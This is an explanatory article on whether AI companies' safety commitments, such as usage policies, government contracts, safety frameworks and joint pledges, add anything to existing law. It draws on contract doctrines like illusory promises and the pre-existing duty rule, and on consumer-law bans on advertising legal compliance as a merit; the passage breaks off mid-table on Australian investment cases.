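# How to tell whether an AI company's safety commitment adds anything to existing law

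## What AI companies promise and what the law already requires

AI companies make safety promises by publishing rules on what customers may do with their models, describing the tests they will run before releasing a powerful system, and signing joint pledges alongside governments. A *commitment* is any published or contractual statement by an AI company that it will, or will not, do or allow something for safety. Some commitments demand more than the law does, but others can sound just as firm while only promising what the company or its customer already had to do.

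Take two invented clauses from a contract between an AI company and a US federal agency. Here is one:

> The agency shall not use the model for illegal surveillance.

And here is the other:

> The agency shall not use the model to track people with location data bought from brokers.

The ban on illegal surveillance doesn't change what the agency may do, because the law already prohibited it and the agency may still conduct any surveillance that was lawful before the signing.

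The ban on bought location data does add to existing law, because an agency that agrees to it gives up data that a gap in American law would otherwise let it use. Data brokers gather personal information, often from phone apps, and sell it. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, explained that US authorities may lawfully buy this information, and that running AI over enough of it could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* names the federal border and immigration agencies among the buyers of phone-location data.

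Warrantless purchases are lawful in the sense that they break no existing statute, according to the law-review article *End-Running Warrants*. But Resch notes that no court appears to have squarely decided whether the Constitution allows them. If a court rules that it does not, the broker clause will mostly forbid what the law already forbids.

The *legal baseline* is everything the law already requires or forbids the party concerned to do, in a stated jurisdiction on a stated date. A *restatement* is a commitment whose wording requires or forbids nothing beyond that baseline. An *added constraint* is the change a commitment makes to the party's conduct beyond the effect of the baseline alone.

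### Four forms of commitment

Most people encounter AI companies' commitments in a usage policy, the published rules for anyone who uses a company's products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, is typical. It applies to everyone who submits inputs, from a person using the phone app to a business building its own software on Claude. Nearly all the duties fall on these users, but Anthropic takes on a few itself. For example, it promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Only Anthropic can change the policy, as it did when its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on malicious hacking.

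A *use restriction* limits what customers may do with a model. Public use restrictions do not always apply to the customers people worry about most. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

The second form is a contract negotiated with a customer. It binds the company and that customer to what each promised, and ordinarily neither can change it without the other's agreement. Outsiders see only what the parties choose to release. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. It then posted what it called the relevant language, but not the whole contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). A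 few days later the two sides agreed on extra wording about surveillance, which OpenAI also posted.

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with one as of December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger protections. Eight of the twelve give conditions for halting development. Customers do not sign the framework. The company writes it and can rewrite it, and all twelve include provisions for updates. Anyone can read a framework, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether the company followed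 it. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have started to attach legal duties to these documents.

Companies also make promises together. In 2023 several signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. By METR's count, sixteen signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. A joint pledge is public from the start and applies only to the companies that sign it. No single signatory can rewrite the common text, but there may also be no procedure for amending or enforcing it, and the White House text has none.

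### The layers of the legal baseline

Finding out what the law already requires of an AI company or its customer takes more work than looking up a statute, because the law comes in layers, and some are much easier to change than others.

Constitutions and statutes rank highest. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable government searches, is the most important provision for surveillance. Changing its text takes a constitutional amendment, though judges can change how it applies. Congress or a state legislature can change a statute by passing another. Regulations, the binding rules that agencies issue under powers a statute gives them, rank below constitutions and statutes. A US agency usually has to publish a proposal and take comments before it can adopt or repeal a regulation.

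An agency's own policy is far easier to change than a statute. The Pentagon's rules on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input are in an internal directive, 3000.09. A deputy secretary approved the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a rapid revision might compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force (Gallego 2026). Neither the 2023 revision nor the 2026 order required a vote in Congress. So if the Pentagon promises a supplier that it will follow Pentagon policy, it can still change what that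 promise requires by rewriting the policy.

An agency can change its practices with even less formal process. Under its former director Christopher Wray, the FBI said that it had bought location data in the past but was not actively using any. This Week in Security reports that the FBI has since resumed buying it. That did not require a new law.

The last layer is a company's existing contracts. Courts enforce contracts, so the law already requires the company to keep the promises in them. If a cloud provider agreed in a 2024 contract to keep a hospital's records inside the country, a 2026 announcement that it will do so adds nothing to its legal obligations.

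The baseline also depends on the date. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they demand someone's phone-location history from a technology company, even if the history covers only a short period. The appeals court in the case had earlier split evenly on the question. In May 2026, a use restriction requiring police customers to get a warrant before demanding two hours of such data would have gone beyond settled law. By July, it would have nearly restated the law, since police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant for a search.

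How much a commitment adds depends just as much on where it applies. The Montana Legislature's *SB 282* (2025) bars state and local agencies from buying precise location data unless they have a warrant or a court-issued investigative subpoena. It took effect on October 1, 2025, according to palabra's *A New Data Privacy Law In Montana Aims to Protect Everyone*. In a contract with a Montana sheriff, the hypothetical broker clause would add very little, because it would only rule out purchases that a court has approved. In a state without such a law, the same clause would prohibit purchases that the police could otherwise legally make.

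Whether a promise adds anything to existing law can depend on who makes it. Federal law bars some companies from selling customer data to the government, but as the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, points out, those companies can sell it to a broker, who can then sell it to the government. If one of those companies promises "We will not sell this data to the government", it is only restating the law, while a broker who promises the same thing gives up sales the law allows.

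### Restating, freezing, attaching and going beyond

A commitment can relate to existing law in four ways. It can restate the law. It can create a *frozen baseline* by holding the parties to the rules of a given date, even if someone later relaxes them. It can add a new check or a new *remedy*, meaning something an injured or entitled party can obtain after a breach, such as damages, a fine or the end of the contract. Or it can forbid conduct that is legal. Four invented clauses on one subject show the difference.

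| Invented clause | What it adds on signing | What it adds if the law is later relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| *Restates:* "The agency will obey surveillance law." | Nothing | Nothing; the promise loosens along with the law |
| *Freezes:* "The agency will obey surveillance law as it stood on January 1, 2026." | Nothing | The old limit stays in place between the parties |
| *Attaches:* "The agency will obey surveillance law. The company may inspect its logs and end service after a violation." | No new prohibition, but a better chance of detection and a further cost | The check and the remedy survive, with fewer violations to apply to |
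| *Goes beyond:* "The agency will not track people with purchased location data." | A ban on something legal | The ban stays |

Company policies often mix restatements of the law with rules that add to it. Anthropic forbids users to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations", which restates existing law. But it also says that it may suspend or terminate the accounts of people who break its policy, which adds a remedy that criminal law does not provide. Later, the policy goes beyond the law. It bans the design of weapons, which licensed arms manufacturers do legally, and it bans tracking people without their consent, including in police investigations, where officers often have legal authority to do so.

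Freezing current law is the kind of commitment most likely to look empty when it isn't. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous-weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the current standards would still apply if the government changed them. Such a freeze would have had no effect on the first day. Its later value depends on which layer of law it covers. Freezing a constitutional right adds little protection in most years, while freezing an agency directive could matter within months. Legislators do this too. Montana's SB 282 borrows a definition from a federal statute "as of October 18, 2024", which keeps Congress from accidentally changing the Montana rule.

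A check can be technical as well as legal. OpenAI says that the Pentagon will get its models only through the cloud, that OpenAI will run safety software to look for forbidden uses, and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances will be involved. If this works as described, the company could notice violations that no court or inspector would have heard about, including violations of existing law.

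Restating existing law becomes a problem when readers mistake the restatement for extra protection, but it is not in itself dishonest. Users often don't know the law, and a plain list of what it forbids can keep some of them out of trouble. A restatement can also settle how the parties interpret an unclear law. OpenAI says that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the company made sure their contract said explicitly that lawful use did not cover it. If a court later decided that the law prohibited less than the Pentagon thought, this clarification might forbid something legal.

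### Who needs to know

Customers need to know whether a use restriction goes beyond the law, because it can prevent them from doing things they are legally entitled to do. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* says law enforcement agencies have reportedly felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance. They would not have had that complaint if the limits covered only surveillance that was already illegal.

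The cost to investors can be much larger. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy of requiring suppliers to accept an *"any lawful use" clause*, which lets the customer use a model for any legal purpose. A company whose restrictions only restate the law can accept this clause without giving anything up. Anthropic could not, because it wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

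Employees may have joined or stayed at a company because of what it promised. After OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, as quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Because such surveillance is legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

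Misreading a company's commitment is riskiest for legislators, who may leave a gap in the law because they believe companies have closed it. CyberScoop reported that on the day of the *Chatrie* ruling, Don Bell, a lawyer at the Project On Government Oversight, argued that Congress still had to outlaw warrantless purchases of data. A company's promise can't replace such a law, even when it goes well beyond what existing law requires, because it covers only that company's models and an agency that dislikes the terms can look for another supplier.

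## How contract law treats empty promises and promises to do one's duty

Contract law has two old rules about promises that give the other side nothing. The first is that words that leave the speaker free to do anything are an *illusory promise*, which does not count as a promise. The second, the *pre-existing duty rule*, is that promising to do what the speaker already had to do generally gives the other side nothing of legal value. Judges developed these rules in disputes over debts, wages and witness fees. Readers of AI companies' commitments face a similar problem, because they need to recognize words that sound binding but change nothing.

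### What each side gives

Courts in the United States and England ordinarily enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. Open Casebook's *Enforceability*, part of an online law textbook, contrasts "I will give you my car" with "I will give you my car for $10,000". The speaker can usually back out of the first promise because it offers a gift, whereas the second proposes a trade.

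American judges often take their definition of consideration from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, professors and practicing lawyers. (The title doesn't use "restatement" in the sense defined earlier.) Under section 71, which Open Casebook's *Bases for Contractual Liability* reprints, each side must want what the other gives and must give something to get it. Each can give an act, a promise or a forbearance (holding back from doing something).

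Use restrictions are promises of forbearance, and the best-known American case on forbearance is *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891). A New York man promised his nephew $5,000 if he would not drink, use tobacco, swear, or play cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew complied, but the uncle died without paying, and his executor argued that the nephew had lost nothing because abstaining was good for him. New York's highest court enforced the promise. It reasoned that the nephew had a legal right to drink and smoke and gave it up because of the promise, and it refused to ask whether his abstaining had benefited anyone.

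In *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, Verkerke asks students to consider how the case would change if New York had already made it illegal to drink, smoke or gamble before 21, or if the uncle had offered the $5,000 for abstaining from armed robbery and homicide. Verkerke leaves the answers open, but on the court's reasoning the nephew who refrains from robbery has given up nothing, because he never had a right to rob anyone.

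The two invented surveillance clauses from the previous section differ in the same way. An agency that agrees not to track people with brokers' location data gives up something it could legally do, like a person who promises not to use tobacco. Agreeing not to conduct illegal surveillance is like promising not to commit armed robbery, because the law already forbids it.

### Promises the speaker can ignore

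Section 2 of the Restatement, reprinted in *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), defines a promise as a sign that someone intends to act, or refrain from acting, in a specified way. The sign must also justify the listener in believing that the speaker has made a commitment. "I will sell you my grain if I feel like it" justifies no such belief. Under the comments on section 77, words that make performance "entirely optional" for the speaker are not a promise.

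Section 77 also covers speakers who keep only some choice. If they can choose between several ways of performing, each option must generally be something that would have counted as consideration on its own. Chest of Books' *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, taken from an older treatise, adds that if the speaker breaks such a promise, the court awards the value of the cheapest option. If an AI company agrees with a customer either to delay a risky release or to publish its reasons for going ahead, it has made a real promise, but the customer should value it as a promise to publish reasons.

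The classic example of an illusory promise comes from *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895). A husband owed an overdue debt, and his wife endorsed a note for it, which would have made her liable too. In exchange, the creditor promised to hold the note "until such time as I want my money", and he then waited about two years. New York's highest court held that the wife owed nothing, because the creditor could have sued as soon as he received the note without breaking his promise, since suing would have shown that he wanted his money.

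The creditor's two years of waiting didn't matter, because the judges looked at what he had agreed to, not at what he did afterwards. Andrews noted that the waiting would have been good consideration if the wife had endorsed the note in return for it. But the parties had exchanged promises, and the creditor's was empty. Similarly, an AI company may behave well for years under a policy it could have dropped on the first day. Its record is evidence of how it will probably behave, but doesn't change what the policy requires.

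Online terms of service often contain a modern version of the creditor's promise. The video-rental company Blockbuster passed customers' rental choices to Facebook, which broadcast them to the customers' friends. Customers sued under a federal privacy law with damages of $2,500 per violation. Blockbuster replied that its terms required customers to take any dispute to a private arbitrator individually. But the same terms let Blockbuster change any part of them "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice.

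A federal trial court applying Texas law held in *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (Lynn, 2009) that Blockbuster's arbitration clause was illusory because nothing in the terms stopped the company from rewriting the clause after a dispute had begun. It didn't matter that Blockbuster hadn't tried to. *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!* (Goldman, 2009) describes Blockbuster's wording as industry-standard. The court decided only whether Blockbuster could enforce the arbitration clause, so the ruling doesn't make every such agreement void.

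Companies can keep a right to change their terms for the future without making those terms illusory. Lynn contrasted Blockbuster's clause with one that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld for Halliburton, an oil-services company. Halliburton could also amend its arbitration program, but no amendment applied to a dispute it already knew about. If it ended the program, it had to give employees ten days' notice, and disputes that had already arisen stayed under the old rules.

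### When courts supply the missing duty

Judges sometimes find a duty that the parties never wrote down. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, was a fashion designer whose approval helped sell clothes. In 1915 she gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements and market her designs for at least a year, with the profits split equally. She then endorsed products without telling him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had never bound himself to do anything. Read literally, their agreement supported her, because Wood had promised her half the profits from any contracts he made but had not promised to make any.

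In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Cardozo held that Wood had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts. For at least a year, Lady Duff-Gordon could earn money from her endorsements only through Wood, so she would earn nothing from them unless he acted. Their agreement also stated that he had a business organization suited to the work, and it required him to send her monthly accounts. It would have been strange for either of them to think that he could take the exclusive right and do nothing with it. The court decided the case by four votes to three.

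The other main limit on discretion is good faith. Under section 205 of the Restatement, each party to a contract must act in good faith when performing or enforcing it. If a buyer may reject goods that do not satisfy it, for example, it can't pretend to be dissatisfied because it has found a lower price elsewhere. In *Serpa v. California Surety Investigations* (2013), a California appeals court held that an arbitration agreement was not illusory even though the employer could change it at its sole discretion, because the employer had to use that power in good faith. The same wording may therefore make a promise empty in Texas but binding in California.

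These rules are most useful for negotiated AI contracts. Suppose a government agency promises to tell its AI supplier about every "significant" misuse of a model. The agency has some discretion over what is significant, but it would be acting in bad faith if it called every case insignificant to avoid making reports. Judges are reluctant to use the duty of good faith to contradict a contract's express terms, however, so the agency would be harder to challenge if the contract let it decide "for any reason or no reason."

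Implied duties help much less with a safety framework that a company posts on its website. Cardozo could infer a promise from how Wood and Lady Duff-Gordon depended on each other under a signed agreement, but readers of a safety framework have not given the company an exclusive right or agreed to share its profits. The duty of good faith under section 205 also applies only where there is a contract, and the company usually doesn't have one with the public.

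### Promises to do what the law already requires

Under the pre-existing duty rule in Section 73 of the Restatement, performing a legal duty owed to someone is not consideration for that person's promise. The rule does not apply if the duty is doubtful or the parties honestly dispute it, or if the performance differs from what the duty required in a way that reflects "more than a pretense of bargain".

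The rule partly exists to stop people from exploiting those who depend on them. Sutton's *Duress by Threatened Breach of Contract* describes it as the traditional control on pressure to change a contract. In 1817, for example, a New York court refused to enforce a captain's promise, made mid-voyage, to pay his crew higher wages than their contract provided. A captain at sea can't easily replace a crew that refuses to work. If courts enforced such promises, sailors would have a reason to wait until they were far from port and then ask for more.

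Judges have also applied the rule to duties that people owe under the general law. In the English case *Collins v Godefroy* (1831), Godefroy summoned Collins, an attorney, to testify in a lawsuit. Collins attended for six days without being called to the stand, then demanded six guineas for his time. The court held that he could not recover the money even if Godefroy had promised it, because the law already obliged a properly summoned witness to attend.

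In 1921, striking miners at a group of Welsh coal mines drove away the workers who ran the pumps that kept the mines from flooding, according to Casemine's summary of *Glamorgan CC v. Glasbrook Bros Ltd*. The local police superintendent wanted to protect the mines with a mobile force, but the mine manager insisted that the pump workers would return only if police stayed on the premises. The superintendent agreed to station seventy constables there, and the manager signed a form promising to pay for them. When the bill for about £2,200 arrived, the company refused to pay, arguing that the police had only done their duty.

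In *Glasbrook Brothers Limited v Glamorgan County Council* (1925), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the police by three to two. Viscount Cave agreed that the police had to take every step they thought necessary to prevent crime, and that they could not charge for it because taxpayers had already paid. But they could charge for special services beyond that duty, such as lending constables to race meetings and weddings. The majority accepted the superintendent's evidence that the mobile force would have been enough, so the seventy constables were a special service. The two dissenters thought that, given the threats, stationing police at the mines was part of the duty. All five judges could accept that the police may not charge for what their duty already requires, but they disagreed about how much it required.

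A promise can count even if it adds very little to an existing duty. In the English case *Ward v Byham* (1956), an unmarried couple had separated, and the father was paying a neighbor £1 a week to look after their daughter. The mother asked to have the girl back. The father wrote that she could, and that he would pay her up to £1 a week, if she could prove that the girl would be "well looked after and happy" and would be free to choose where to live. He stopped paying after the mother married someone else. When she sued, he pointed out that the law already required her, and not him, to support the child.

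The mother won *Ward v Byham*. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that performing a duty should count as consideration because the other person benefits from it, which would do away with much of the pre-existing duty rule. In an older case, *Crowhurst And Mary His Wife v Laverack* (1852), the court took the opposite view. It thought that a mother gave nothing by agreeing to support her child, but would give something if she also agreed not to seek a legal finding that the man was the father. Casemine's *Ward v. Byham* notes that the *Ward* court also emphasized the father's conditions about the girl's welfare and choice. On that narrower reading, the pre-existing duty rule survives, because the law required the mother to support her daughter but not to keep the girl happy.

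### Three questions for an AI commitment

*Can the promisor opt out at will?* Suppose an AI company promised, "We will pause development whenever we judge the risks to be unacceptable." The company could keep this promise while building almost anything, just as the creditor in *Strong* could keep his while suing at once. A good way to check for this problem is to try to describe a breach. Under section 33 of the Restatement, a contract's terms are certain enough only if they give a court a basis for deciding whether someone has broken them and what the remedy should be. If the company could breach its promise only by secretly judging the risks unacceptable and carrying on, outsiders would almost never be able to show a breach.

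The same question applies to a customer's promise to obey a restriction. The clause "The agency will keep a human in control where it considers this appropriate" leaves the choice with the party it is meant to restrict. A right to change the text also matters, because AI companies do revise their safety frameworks. A company that promised to give sixty days' notice of any change and to keep applying the old rules to models it had already released would be closer to Halliburton than to Blockbuster.

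Deciding whether a commitment exceeds an AI company's legal duty requires first establishing what that duty is, just as the judges in *Glasbrook* had to decide what the police were already obliged to do. If a statute requires developers to report serious safety incidents to a regulator within fifteen days, a company that promises to meet that deadline is like the witness in *Collins*, promising only what the law already requires. A promise to report within three days would exceed the duty, as the provision of extra constables did in *Glasbrook*.

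A promise that seems to repeat the law can still be valuable if nobody is sure what the law requires. In lawsuits, two people who disagree about whether one owes the other money often settle for part of it. The settlement is generally binding even if a judge would have found that nothing was due, because each side gave up the chance of winning. But the doubt has to be honest. A company could not make its ban on credit-card fraud count as a concession by claiming to be unsure whether fraud is illegal.

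Whether the Constitution allows agencies to buy location data without a warrant is unsettled, which leaves room for honest doubt of this kind. An agency that promises not to make such purchases gives up a position it could defend in court. The promise has value when made, even if a court later rules against the purchases.

The duty to take reasonable care is vague in a different way. American negligence law imposes it on companies in many situations, but it is hard to say exactly which tests a careful developer would run on a powerful new model. If a company promises to run a specific test before every release, people can check whether it did so instead of arguing about what was reasonable. Judges could disagree, as they did in *Glasbrook*, about whether the test was an extra or already part of the duty, but the promise would be useful in either case.

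### Where the comparison breaks down

Judges use these doctrines to decide whether to enforce a bargain, not whether it makes anyone safer. In *Strong*, the judges found the creditor's promise empty and released the wife from hers, but they did not order him to wait longer for payment. Blockbuster's customers likewise escaped the arbitration clause, but Blockbuster did not have to write better terms. If a court found an AI company's safety promise to a customer illusory, the customer might be released from something it had promised in return, but the ruling would not make the company more careful.

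A promise can also satisfy contract law without improving safety. The court in *Hamer* asked only whether the nephew had given up a legal freedom, not whether that freedom was important. By that standard, a customer who agreed not to use a model for writing poems would have given good consideration. Under *Ward*, if an agency promised to obey surveillance law and to send its supplier a letter about it every year, a generous judge might find that the letter went beyond the agency's duty. For someone worried about surveillance, how much a promise adds to existing duties matters more than whether it adds anything.

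A valid contract does not need every clause to add something. When a supplier sells an agency access to a model, the money and the access are consideration for each other, so a clause in which the agency agrees to obey surveillance law can simply restate that law without making the contract invalid. The clause may even be enforceable. If the agency breaks the law, it also breaks the contract, and the supplier may be able to claim a remedy it would not otherwise have had. Whether outsiders could sue on such a clause is a harder question. The fact that a contract is legally binding therefore does not show that a particular clause adds to existing law.

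Contract law also counts some promises that require no new conduct, because Section 73 covers only duties owed to the person who makes the return promise. Suppose a cloud provider has promised one hospital to keep all its servers inside the country, and then sells a second hospital the same promise. The second promise requires nothing beyond the legal baseline, but it adds a remedy, since the second hospital gains a right to sue if the provider moves a server abroad.

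The biggest difference is that most public safety pledges are not bargains. In *Mills v. Wyman* (1825), a stranger named Daniel Mills cared for a sick 25-year-old man. The man's father wrote to Mills promising to pay the expenses, then changed his mind. The Massachusetts court thought the father was wrong to break his promise but would not enforce it, because Mills had already provided the care and had not done so in exchange for it. An AI company that announces a safety policy and asks for nothing in return is in a similar position under contract law, however sincere the announcement. Under Section 21 of the Restatement, a promise may also fail to create a contract if the speaker makes clear that it should have no legal effect.

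Some public promises become contracts. In *St. Peter v. Pioneer Theatre Corp.* (1940), an Iowa movie theater advertised a $275 prize for anyone who signed its register and came forward within three minutes of hearing their name called. The state's supreme court held that a winner could sue for the money because the theater had asked people to do these things, even though they were trivial. An AI company that publicly offers to pay for reports of security flaws is making the same kind of offer. Usage policies can also be part of a contract, since customers usually agree to them to use the product, but they mostly impose duties on the customer.

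People who rely on a promise made without a bargain have one other legal argument, promissory estoppel. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a court may enforce a promise without consideration if the speaker should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and it would be unjust to let the speaker break it. Metzger and Phillips found that courts had even protected people who relied on indefinite promises, but that such cases were relatively rare and controversial. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of an AI company's published safety policy might try this argument. The company would probably reply that its policy allowed changes at any time, so the engineer should not have relied on it.

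## How consumer law treats legal compliance advertised as a merit

Contract law rarely applies when a company makes a public pledge without asking for anything in return. Consumer law often does, because it governs the impression a business gives its customers, whether or not they bargained over the wording. Most of its advertising rules target false statements, but a few target literally true statements in which a business takes credit for something the law already requires. These rules are the closest existing law comes to banning companies from presenting a restatement of their legal duties as a safety commitment.

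### Statutory rights presented as a favor

An annex to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Point 10 bars traders from presenting rights that consumers already have by law as a distinctive feature of their offer. For most misleading practices, a court or authority must find that the average consumer would probably have decided differently without them. The listed practices need no such finding, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026).

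The United Kingdom kept the ban after leaving the EU. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance for British traders, gives the example of an online shop for men's suits. The shop promises a refund within 14 days, no questions asked, and adds that customers won't find this offer elsewhere. British law ordinarily gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel, so customers would find the same offer almost everywhere. The shop may well pay every refund, but it misleads customers by suggesting that the offer is rare.

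Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered how strong that suggestion must be in *Geld-Zurück-Garantie III* (2014) ("Money-Back Guarantee III"). In February 2011, an online shop for printer supplies listed six selling points, and a competitor sued over three of them. The shop had offered a 14-day money-back guarantee on its compatible products, with return postage paid, and had said that the statutory two-year warranty "of course" applied to everything and that it shipped goods at its own risk.

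A regional court prohibited all three statements. The appeals court allowed them, reasoning that the shop had not highlighted any of them, since each was only one item in a list of six. The Federal Court rejected that reasoning. A seller breaks the rule if it gives consumers the false impression that it stands out from its competitors by voluntarily granting them a right, even if the statement isn't in large type or a prominent position.

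By that test, the money-back guarantee and the shipping promise were both unlawful. German law already let online buyers withdraw from the purchase or return the goods, and made the seller bear the risk of loss in transit. Listing these protections among the products' advantages made them look like extras. The warranty line was lawful because the words "statutory" and "of course" made clear that buyers were getting nothing beyond the law. But it counted against the other two claims, because labeling one right as statutory made readers more likely to think the unlabeled ones were voluntary.

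The shop had to stop making the two claims and was liable for any damage they had caused its competitor. It also had to pay €910.71 toward the cost of the competitor's warning letter, but it was not fined.

Readers of an AI company's policy could easily draw the same inference. If the company marks one item in a list of safety commitments as a legal requirement, they will reasonably assume the rest are voluntary. A company that labels any commitment as legally required should therefore label every commitment that restates existing law.

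### Requirements that apply to every competitor

Point 10 covers rights that consumers have against a seller, such as refunds and warranties, but not the rules that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) added point 10a to cover those rules. Point 10a bans traders from presenting a requirement as a distinctive feature of their offer if the law imposes it on every product in that category on the EU market. The directive's preamble gives the example of advertising a product as free of a chemical that the law already bans from all such products. Member states have had to apply the rule since September 27, 2026, so courts have had little time to interpret it.

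Traders may still advertise that they comply with a rule that some competing products escape. In the example from the directive's preamble, EU law requires sustainable fishing but does not apply the same rules to imported fish, so sellers of EU fish may promote its sustainability. In June 2026 the European Commission said, in answer to a question, that traders may also advertise compliance with a non-EU law if that law binds only some of the competing products sold in the EU. This answer gives the preliminary views of the Commission's staff, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

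The fish exception shows that a statement can be useful to shoppers without adding a constraint. A fishing company that promises to follow the EU rules is only restating its legal duties, but shoppers comparing its fish with imports learn something true that may affect their choice. The test in point 10a is whether the law treats competing products alike, while the legal baseline is what a particular party has to do.

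The same directive deals separately with claims about benefits that are irrelevant for other reasons, such as labeling bottled water gluten-free. No law requires water to be gluten-free, but it naturally is, so no brand deserves credit for it. Such claims are not on the blacklist, so authorities have to judge each case. The Commission added that a benefit can be worth advertising even if most competing products share it. For example, people with a nickel allergy want to know which jewelry is nickel-free.

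Sellers may still tell customers about the law, and the EU now requires shops to do so. Buyers of goods have a legal guarantee of at least two years, and since September 2026 shops have had to display a standard notice about it. Manufacturers that guarantee a whole product's durability for more than two years at no extra cost have a separate label. It must also remind buyers of the legal guarantee, so that they don't confuse the two. An AI company could likewise publish one list of what the law already forbids and another of what the company forbids in addition.

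Member states have to write the directive into their own law, and the penalties differ between them. The German federal government's bill to amend the country's unfair-competition act, *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen den unlauteren Wettbewerb* (2025), copied point 10a almost word for word. Companies with annual turnover above €1.25 million could be fined up to 4 percent of their turnover in the affected EU countries, but only for widespread infringements, which harm consumers in several countries. In a domestic dispute like the one over printer supplies, a competitor would still have to go to court.

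The German government expects the new rules to leave fewer environmental claims and labels in advertising, and thinks the remaining ones may be more reliable. This is an argument for banning some true statements, because if every seller boasts about obeying the law, shoppers will have more trouble finding the one that does something extra. But a promise to obey the law can be informative in a market where many sellers break it. The German court's approach would let a law-abiding seller mention its compliance, as long as it makes clear that the law requires it.

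### Landfill gas and chicken

The United States has no equivalent of the EU blacklist, but federal agencies have dealt with the same practice for particular products, such as carbon offsets. The buyer of an offset pays for emissions cuts elsewhere to make up for their own emissions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law against deceptive business practices, considers it deceptive to claim that an offset represents an emission reduction if the law required that reduction or the activity behind it (*Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, 2015, section 260.5, usually known as the Green Guides). In the FTC's example, a company offers to offset customers' "dirty" driving habits by capturing methane at a landfill, but state law already requires the landfill to capture all of its methane. Drivers who buy the offset are paying for something that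 would have happened without them. The term for this missing quality in carbon-credit standards is *additionality*, meaning that the claimed benefit would not have happened anyway.

For the FTC, it doesn't matter whether other landfills have to obey the same rule. If only one landfill in the country had to capture its methane, its owner still could not sell the reduction as an offset. By contrast, the fish exception in EU law lets traders advertise a duty that their competitors don't have. The FTC's approach is a better model for judging an AI company's commitment because it starts from what the party making the claim already has to do.

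The Green Guides also cover real but tiny additions. A rug maker that raises the recycled content of its rugs from 2 to 3 percent can truthfully advertise "50% more recycled content than before", but the FTC thinks the claim probably gives a false impression of a significant increase. An AI company that lengthened a legally required safety test from two days to three could truthfully advertise "50% more safety testing than before", and would probably give the same false impression.

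The guides are not binding, so if the FTC takes a company to court, it must prove that the claim was deceptive under the general statute. Unlike the EU bans, the guides cover sales between businesses. In December 2022, the FTC opened a regular review of the guides with a notice of the same name, *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2022), which asked the public whether to keep, change or withdraw them.

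The US Department of Agriculture is more lenient about chicken labels. Federal rules do not allow farmers to give hormones to poultry, but a producer may still print "no hormones added" on the package as long as it adds the statement "Federal regulations prohibit the use of hormones." On beef, shoppers can learn something about the producer from the same claim, because farmers may legally give hormones to cattle.

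An AI company could easily copy the poultry rule in its usage policy by writing, "You may not use our model to produce child sexual abuse material. The law already prohibits this." Users would still see the warning, and nobody would mistake it for extra protection.

### Claims that would add something if they were true

False claims are a different problem. The German printer shop could honor its money-back guarantee every time and still mislead customers, because the law already gave them that right. An investment fund that promises to avoid gambling companies offers something extra, since the law allows it to invest in them. If the fund then buys shares in one, its promise is false, but finding that out requires checking what the fund bought, not comparing the promise with the law.

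Three Australian cases about investment exclusions are the closest parallel to AI use restrictions. In each case, a firm published limits on its investments that went beyond the law, then failed to apply them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial regulator, sued all three firms in the Federal Court, which imposed large penalties.

| Firm | What it told investors | What it did | Penalty |
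|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Its "ethically conscious" bond fund screened out issuers with significant business in certain industries, including fossil fuels | It left about 74% of the fund, by market value, unscreened against the relevant criteria | A$12.9 million (2024) |
| Mercer | Its "Sustainable Plus" retirement options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol production or gambling | It invested in companies from all three groups, including 19 in gambling | A$11.3 million (2024) |
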